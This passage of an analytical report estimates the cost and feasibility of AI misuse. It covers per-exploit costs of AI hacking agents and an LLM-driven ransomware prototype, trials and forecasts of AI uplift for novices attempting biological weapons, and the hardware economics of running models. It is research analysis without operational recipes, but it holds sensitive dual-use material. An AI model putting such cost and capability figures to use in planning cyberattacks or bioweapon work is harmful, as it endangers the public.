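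Larger tests gave mixed results. *FORGE* (2026) cites CVE-Bench, in which a team of agents given descriptions of 40 critical web application vulnerabilities exploited at most 13% of them. If each run cost $3.52, as in the one-day study, each success would cost at least $27, slightly more than the assumed cost of a human expert. *FORGE* also cites CVE-GENIE, a system that reproduced 51% of 841 published vulnerabilities at an average of $2.77 each. If that average includes failed attempts, each success cost about $5.40. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports a test of three leading agents on 80 published vulnerabilities and concludes that the technology needs significant advances before it becomes practical.

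These studies show that the cost per success depends heavily on which vulnerabilities researchers choose. Because they used different models and definitions of success, their results do not refute the $8.80 figure.

### The forecast for cheaper agents

Zhu and colleagues expected an agent of GPT-4's level to become three to six times cheaper within one to two years (by mid-2025 to mid-2026). They noted that the price of GPT-3.5 had fallen threefold in a year and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cost half as much as GPT-3.5.

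An average run in the one-day study used 347,000 input tokens, mostly web pages and program logs, and 1,700 output tokens. The table below shows what the same number of tokens would cost at later prices. The GPT-5.6-sol price comes from *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Android security, and the Claude Mythos Preview price comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Model and date of price | Price per million (input / output) | Cost of the same run | Change from early 2024 |
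|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, early 2024 | $10 / $30 | $3.52 | (the original) |
| GPT-4o, late 2024 | $2.50 / $10 | $0.88 | 4 times cheaper |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, November 2026 | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.09 | 39 times cheaper |
| GPT-5.6-sol, 2026 | $5 / $30 | $1.79 | 2 times cheaper |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | $8.89 | 2.5 times more expensive |

On price alone, the forecast underestimated the fall in cost. GPT-4o brought the cost into the predicted range within months, and cheaper models have since brought it far below that range. But the factor of 39 holds only if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite can exploit as many of the 15 vulnerabilities as GPT-4 did. The comparison also ignores discounts for repeated input. Agents resend much of the same text at every step, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has stored. If 90% of the input qualified for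 this discount, the GPT-5.6-sol run would cost about $0.40 instead of $1.79.

There is direct evidence of cheap hacking in 2026, but for a different task. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) built an agent that searches the code of JavaScript packages, which programmers use as building blocks, for four kinds of vulnerability. The agent cost 8.9 cents per package. They also report a cost of 8.4 cents per valid exploit, but that figure leaves out the packages where the agent failed.

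Their test on 260 recently released packages gives a better idea of the cost of finding new vulnerabilities. The agent produced exploits for 84 packages, and the researchers confirmed that 36 of them were valid. At an average of 8.9 cents per package, the search cost about $23, or 64 cents for each package with a valid exploit. Zhu and colleagues' figure of $24.39 is about 38 times as high, but this task was easier in some ways, since the agent could read the source code and the researchers had chosen packages that contained suspicious patterns. The true cost was probably somewhat higher than 64 cents, because the 8.9-cent average includes many older packages, which tend to be smaller than new ones.

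A June 2026 post by the security company RunSybil is another sign of falling costs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the post in its references. According to the post's title, RunSybil reproduced top results from AIxCC, a US government contest for software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, for $600 with models that anyone can use.

Researchers have used some of the savings to attempt harder tasks. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that agents reproducing known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, cost $4.00 to $4.70 per flaw, failures included. That is about what a run against a simple website cost in 2024, so comparing costs per attempt without accounting for difficulty would miss the change over those two years.

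### Ransomware for 70 cents

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which a language model carries out the attack on an infected computer, from surveying the files to writing the ransom note. They report that a complete run uses 23,000 tokens and costs about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

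The study's estimate of the run's cost is 3 to 24 times too high. When the study appeared, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, so the run's 23,000 tokens would have cost $0.03 if they were all input and $0.23 if they were all output. The estimate works out to about $30 per million tokens, which was the price of output from GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers may have used an old price.

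The token count might not apply to GPT-5 either. Raz and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware. GPT-5 might have used more or fewer tokens, or refused the task. Raz and colleagues add that small open-weight models can reduce the cost to zero, but this excludes the cost of the computer that runs them. The smaller model they tested was also less reliable. It wrote the encryption correctly in only one of eight cases, while the larger one always did.

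Correcting the price makes almost no difference to the economics of ransomware, because both 70 cents and 23 cents are negligible next to the average payout of more than $2 million in 2025 that Raz and colleagues cite. More importantly, the 70 cents leaves out everything that happens before and after the run. The prototype does not break into the computer, spread through a network or negotiate with the victim.

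### New capability at a higher price

The strongest models can do hacking tasks for thousands of dollars, much more than $8.80. Hacking has not become more expensive, though, because GPT-4 could not do these tasks at any price.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company considered it too capable at hacking for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in important software first.

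Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used the model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability that let an attacker crash other people's computers over a network. They report that the run that found the vulnerability cost under $50 and the whole search, which took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000.

Only the $20,000 figure is the cost of discovery, because nobody knew in advance which of the thousand runs would find the vulnerability. An average run cost up to $20 and one in a thousand succeeded, so the cost per success was up to $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000. An attacker who budgeted $50 would probably have found nothing of comparable importance. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight.

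The $20,000 may overstate or understate what an attacker would pay to find a usable vulnerability. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker who could use any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each. But Anthropic searched many programs and described some of its most interesting results. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000, and the vulnerability that Carlini and colleagues chose to describe would be hard to use in an attack. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit. If each scan cost the same as an OpenBSD run, every thousand scans added as much as $20,000 to the total.

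Mythos Preview did better against Linux when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the computer and wanted full control. Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known vulnerabilities. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The researchers describe two of these exploits. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other, which was more complicated, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

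Both figures cover only successful attempts. If failures cost about the same and just over half of attempts work, the cost per success is almost twice as high, or up to about $4,000 for exploits like the second. The model started from published flaws, so these figures exclude the cost of finding them. Both exploits also depend on a setting that is turned off on most well-protected computers.

The only comparison with human work is a loose one. Expert testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. At the $50 an hour that the 2024 studies assumed, two 40-hour weeks of human work would cost $4,000, about the same as the AI. As in 2024, the AI's clearer advantage is its speed and the number of attempts that can run at once. Attackers who exploit one-day vulnerabilities need to act before users install the fix, so saving two weeks may be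 worth more to them than saving $2,000.

*Aftershock* also indicates what researchers now expect to spend. Its pipeline uses GPT-5.6-sol to turn Linux kernel fixes into exploits for Android phones, with a limit of $1,250 per experiment. That limit is 142 times what a successful one-day exploit cost in 2024, though the average experiment may cost less.

The most expensive result is in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of tokens to find the attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the work of recovering a secret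 key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

Tokens cost far more than labour here, unlike in phishing. At $50 an hour, even a 40-hour week of the researcher's time would add only $2,000. The $100,000 did not buy a usable attack, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic gives roughly the same cost for a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. That project produced a billion output tokens, which would cost $125,000 at Mythos Preview's list price before counting any input. The $100,000 figure is therefore either a loose approximation or based on a lower price.

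### A better model or a bigger budget

Some security researchers doubted that Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and came to different conclusions about writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index of hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models similar, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

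ExploitGym, one of the harder tests, contains 898 known vulnerabilities and allows two hours for each. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, exploited 15. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token but succeeds about ten times as often, so its cost per success is about half that of Opus 4.6 if the two models use similar numbers of tokens.

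The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Published Linux kernel vulnerabilities with fixes rose similarly, from 2,439 in 2025 to 5,031 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Aftershock*.

More spending could explain much of this. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. At $20 a run, the full amount would pay for five million runs, or 5,000 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD. An older model would probably also have found many vulnerabilities with that many runs.

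Two other observations support this explanation. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, reviewed Mythos Preview's results and found one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools.

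Neither observation is conclusive. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among hundreds of files. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. That suggests earlier models were good at finding flaws, which is also Epoch AI's interpretation.

A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code. Anthropic came close to this by running several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes and Mythos Preview 595, a little over twice as many. Since Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, Opus 4.6 probably found more minor flaws per dollar, and may have been better value for an attacker who wants a list of possible weaknesses. But Mythos Preview also produced working attacks on these programs,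 taking full control in ten cases, which Opus 4.6 never did.

How long this remains true depends on how quickly others catch up. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or by May 2027 at the latest. *SoK* also lists an October 2026 Epoch AI publication titled "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap". The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation.

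### Recorded attacks

In 2024, Fang and colleagues selected about 50 real websites that seemed old and neglected, and their agent found a vulnerability in one of them. That site held no personal information. If the agent made one run per site at $4.19, the vulnerability cost about $210 to find, about 21 times the published $9.81. The lower figure came from sites that the researchers knew were vulnerable, whereas an attacker on the open internet also pays for attempts on sites with no vulnerability.

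Criminals and governments have since used agents in real attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting invalid passwords.

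These cases confirm that agents can carry out much of a real attack, but they do little to help check the cost estimates, because Anthropic did not publish what the attackers spent. Token costs probably did not hold such attackers back, since a single ransom of $500,000 would pay for 25 searches the size of the one on OpenBSD. The Chinese group also relied mainly on existing hacking tools, so the cost of finding a new vulnerability mattered little to it.

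In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be the prototype that Raz and colleagues had built for their study.

In June 2026 it was too early to judge the warnings about Mythos Preview by what followed the general release of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI recorded that month that sceptics were citing the lack of a catastrophe, but the model had been out for only weeks, and criminals had been slow to take up ChatGPT. OpenAI's safeguards may also have helped prevent a catastrophe, and an attacker with an equally capable open-weight model would not face them.

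## Help with biological weapons: forecasts and trials

Researchers can't safely test a biological attack the way they can test a hacking agent on private copies of real software. Estimates of how much AI helps people make biological weapons therefore rely on written questions, harmless laboratory exercises and expert judgement. They address feasibility more than cost, because AI tokens are a trivial part of the total.

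The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, normally the internet. Researchers express it as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If the share of people who succeed rises from 1% to 11%, the uplift is elevenfold, or 10 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is also 10 points, but only 1.2-fold.

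### The first experiments

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the evidence, describes a 2023 exercise in which three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to plan a biological attack. No group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped.

RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared attack planning with and without a chatbot in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, using models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

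Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could help with, but added that they had not measured how far beyond.

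The experiment had so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect. The teams' published scores give a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a chatbot. One of the chatbots also refused many questions, and its users went back to Google, so the result partly reflects that model's safeguards.

OpenAI published a similar experiment with GPT-4 in January 2024 and also found no statistically significant effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating either result as conclusive.

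Mouton and colleagues also looked at past attacks. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, 36 (0.017%) used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. They reported the share as 0.0001%, which is more than 100 times too low.

### A forecast that was too slow

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory work has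 gone wrong.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

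In a later survey by the institute, conducted after o3 had passed the test, the median estimate of the risk of a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two groups of respondents differed, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's result. Others may have thought the test mattered less than the earlier group had supposed.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

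### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

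Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

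Other results slightly favoured the group with models. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks.

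The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks, because so few people completed them. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI models, it had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or a doubling, but probably not with a tripling.

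The cost of using AI models had almost no effect on the outcome. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $56 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Each participant's 156 hours would be worth $3,900 at $25 an hour. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table combines the forecasts reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) with the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

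| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for people with models was about five times too high. Superforecasters were the most accurate on both success rates, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices. The ratio between their two forecasts was 1.3, which was closer to the observed ratio than any other group's and similar to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

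Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may prove too low, as the forecasts of slow progress on the virology test did.

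### Why test scores ran ahead of laboratory results

In the virology test, models answered questions that experts had written in technical language, with the relevant details included. In the laboratory trial, novices had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, recognise bad answers and then do the work by hand. Forecasters could therefore underestimate how fast models would improve and still overestimate how much those models would help novices.

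Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied the stage in between, where people use models but do all the work on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices did not know how to make full use of the models' ability.

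In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to AI models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the easiest core task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

Even large uplift on one step may add little to the chance of finishing a project. Suppose a project has three steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%. A model that guaranteed success on one step would add 60 percentage points on a test of that step but raise the chance of finishing the project to only 16%.

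*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges what many people took the trial to prove, that novices were held back by a lack of practical skill, which text can't teach. The paper presents a reanalysis of one core task by SecureBio and RAND. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with models requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also chose a suitable method. The 12 successes were therefore 41% of the people who could have succeeded, rather than 21%.

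Choosing materials and a method is desk work, and the transcripts show that models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

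Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the people without models completed a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though they were given a working laboratory.

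Written tests are still useful because developers can run them on every new model, and a model that fails them is unlikely to make a novice an expert. A high score does not show that a novice could act on the model's advice. Trials measure directly whether a novice can, but they take months. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, and by then the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

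### What developers say about newer models

The obvious objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls below the higher threshold of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

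This judgement is compatible with the trial's result, since it concerns a model more than a year newer and "meaningfully help" is not quantified. It also relies on less direct evidence about laboratory work. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and both assessed written plans.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from testing the next version against the higher threshold. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review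 of the September judgement, urged Anthropic to develop new tests, enlarge its human trials and commission independent assessments.

Another developer reached a more reassuring conclusion on weak evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Reflection's own model or a rival's, Kimi K3, to plan how to make a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. But comparing two models can't by itself show that neither helps, and the novices did no laboratory work. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

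A little evidence also comes from real use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. These users were not novices, so their cases provide little evidence about the kind of uplift that Hong and colleagues measured.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

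A trial result does not show how likely an attack is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, tried to estimate the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups from such results. Righetti, who also worked on Hong and colleagues' trial, estimated a 0.15% chance that such an attack would cause an epidemic in a given year, rising to 1.0% if AI passed two thresholds and nobody took further precautions. The first threshold is that a randomised trial shows AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a certain complexity. The second is that a panel like RAND's rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

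The table shows the main inputs. Where AI changes a value, the arrow leads from today's estimate to the one with AI.

| Input | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
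| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives 0.17% without AI and 2.4% with it. The published figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, come from simulations that vary every input, so they need not match exactly. But the row for people caught or stopped looks reversed, because it lists trained biologists as the easiest to stop. If its percentages are the shares who get through, the total with AI falls to 1.4%, closer to the published figure, and the total without AI stays at 0.17%.

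On that reading, greater skill alone raises the risk from 0.17% to 0.8%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that AI makes people without biology PhDs twice as likely to try. Hong and colleagues tested only skill, mainly that of the graduates, because most participants were studying science or engineering. A 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of the 10-point threshold. The tasks were easier than the real work, since participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

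RAND's experiment is relevant to the planning threshold, which the 2023 models did not meet. Neither experiment provides evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, or how often an attack would cause an epidemic.

Righetti's 90% intervals are wide and overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, with typical 90% ranges of 0.01% to 1% and 0.1% to 3.3%. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had seen Righetti's figures.

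Even the modest gap between the medians could affect policy. Righetti estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year and values them at about $100 billion ($8.3 million each), which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths a year, worth $50 billion at the same rate, which falls short of that definition.

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a smaller effect than the one in Righetti's scenario. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them, they raised their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's sevenfold increase follows from a gain of only 10 percentage points. The estimates differ partly because the survey's baseline includes laboratory accidents, which better-informed novices would not make much more common,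 and because Righetti's scenario also assumes better attack plans and more people willing to try.

Waiting to see whether such an epidemic happens would not settle the matter soon. The chance of ten years without one is 98.5% at a yearly risk of 0.15%, and 90% at a yearly risk of 1.0%.

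## How hardware, number precision, batching and prices change an estimate

Tokens were a small part of the cost in most of the cases so far, but they make up all of Patel's camera estimate. Estimates of token costs usually start from a provider's list price. Someone who runs an open-weight model pays for hardware instead, and the same model on the same chips can cost $29 or 23 cents per million tokens, depending on how they run it.

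### Reading and writing

For every token, an AI chip does about two arithmetic operations with each of the model's parameters, which it must first load from memory. To process input, the chip loads each parameter once and uses it for many tokens together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process the input.

Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before. The chip must reload the parameters for every token, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that chips typically use less than a tenth of their computing power while writing.

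Batching reduces this waste. The chip loads the parameters once and writes the next token of many requests in a single step. Three formulas give the approximate cost:

time per step ≈ (bytes of weights + batch × bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth

tokens per second = batch ÷ time per step

cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second) × 1,000,000

The weights are the model's parameters, and the batch is the number of requests. The stored context is the intermediate results the model keeps for each request so that it does not have to reprocess earlier text. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can load per second.

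### A worked example

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and runs on two accelerators that together rent for $5 an hour. Each loads 3.35 terabytes a second, the speed of NVIDIA's H100. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take 140 gigabytes. Loading them once per token takes 140 ÷ 6,700 = 0.0209 seconds, which allows at most about 47.9 tokens a second for a single request. The cost is $5 ÷ (3,600 × 47.9) × 1,000,000, or about $29 per million tokens.

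| Number precision | Batch | Stored context per request | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | not counted | 48 | $29 |
| 8 bits | 1 | not counted | 96 | $14.50 |
| 4 bits | 1 | not counted | 191 | $7.25 |
| 8 bits | 64 | not counted | 6,126 | $0.23 |
| 8 bits | 64 | 2,000 tokens | 4,714 | $0.29 |

Halving the number precision halves the cost, and processing requests in batches of 64 divides it by up to 64. An estimate that assumes 16-bit numbers and one request at a time can therefore be up to 128 times as high as one that assumes 8-bit numbers and batches of 64.

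A single user can batch requests. A propagandist can have the model write 64 posts at once, and an agency can have it describe 64 camera frames. The 400 million tokens in Musser's example of 10 million posts would cost $11,600 at the top row's rate and $91 at the $0.23 rate. An agent breaking into a network has to see the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it gains from batching only if the hardware is serving other requests at the same time.

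### When computing speed is the limit

A larger batch means more arithmetic per step, and at some point the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, therefore takes the time per step to be whichever of the two is longer. Without stored context, they are equal when

batch = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

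An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a batch size of about 295 requests. Beyond that size, adding requests no longer lowers the cost, which in the example is about 5 cents per million tokens. Reading input at full speed also costs about 5 cents per million tokens, which helps explain why providers charge less for input than for output.

Stored context can keep the cost above that minimum. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token of context takes up about 0.16 megabytes of memory at 8 bits. Once each request has more than about 1,450 tokens of context, loading that context takes longer than the arithmetic, however large the batch.

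Context also takes up memory. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes. At 16 bits, the weights leave 20 gigabytes free, enough for about 30 requests with 2,000 tokens of context each. Storing both weights and context at 8 bits makes room for about 270. When the memory is full, a million tokens cost about $1.10 at 16 bits and 12 cents at 8 bits. Halving the precision then cuts the cost to about a ninth, rather than half, because it also allows a much larger batch.

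### From the formula to a real bill

Real systems are slower than the formula predicts. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), a small model on a consumer graphics card reached about 63% of the speed the formula allows for a single request, and batches larger than 8 brought no further gain. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared several chips, each serving one request, and found that the H100 used the smallest share of its memory bandwidth. Preparing each step takes a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of the total when the chip is fast.

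Idle time raises the cost further. A renter pays for every hour, so if the chips are busy half the time, each token costs twice as much. If a chip reaches 63% of the theoretical speed and is busy half the time, the table's 29 cents per million tokens rises to about 94 cents. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 90 cents from a company that served Llama 3 70B. The close match is partly luck, since the assumption that chips are busy half the time is invented, but the calculation shows how ordinary inefficiencies can triple a theoretical cost.

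Large models widen the gap between good and bad set-ups. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Different requests need different parameters, so a small batch still makes the chips load a large part of the model. Yuan and Long give three costs for its output:

| Set-up | Users at once | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s at a comfortable speed | about 16 | $21 |
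| 8 H100s at below reading speed | 100 | $9.41 |
| 96 accelerators working as one system | thousands | $0.26 |

The 80-fold range comes from one model on similar chips. But Yuan and Long recommend a rival chip for small users, so they have a reason to make eight H100s look expensive. If the model runs at 4 bits, a version of the formula that counts only the parameters a batch is likely to use gives about 2,600 tokens a second for 16 users, while Yuan and Long report 270. Communication between the chips explains some of the difference, and better software might remove much of the rest.

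Most attackers who run their own hardware also can't achieve the 26-cent figure, because it requires a constant stream of requests and a cluster that Yuan and Long estimate costs $4 million to $13 million. But an attacker can still benefit from such a cluster by paying a company that runs one.

### Renting and buying

Cost estimates depend on whether they use the rents customers pay or the rents advertised. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid an average of $2.74 per H100 per hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, the two chips in the example would cost $5.48 or $7.06 an hour instead of $5.

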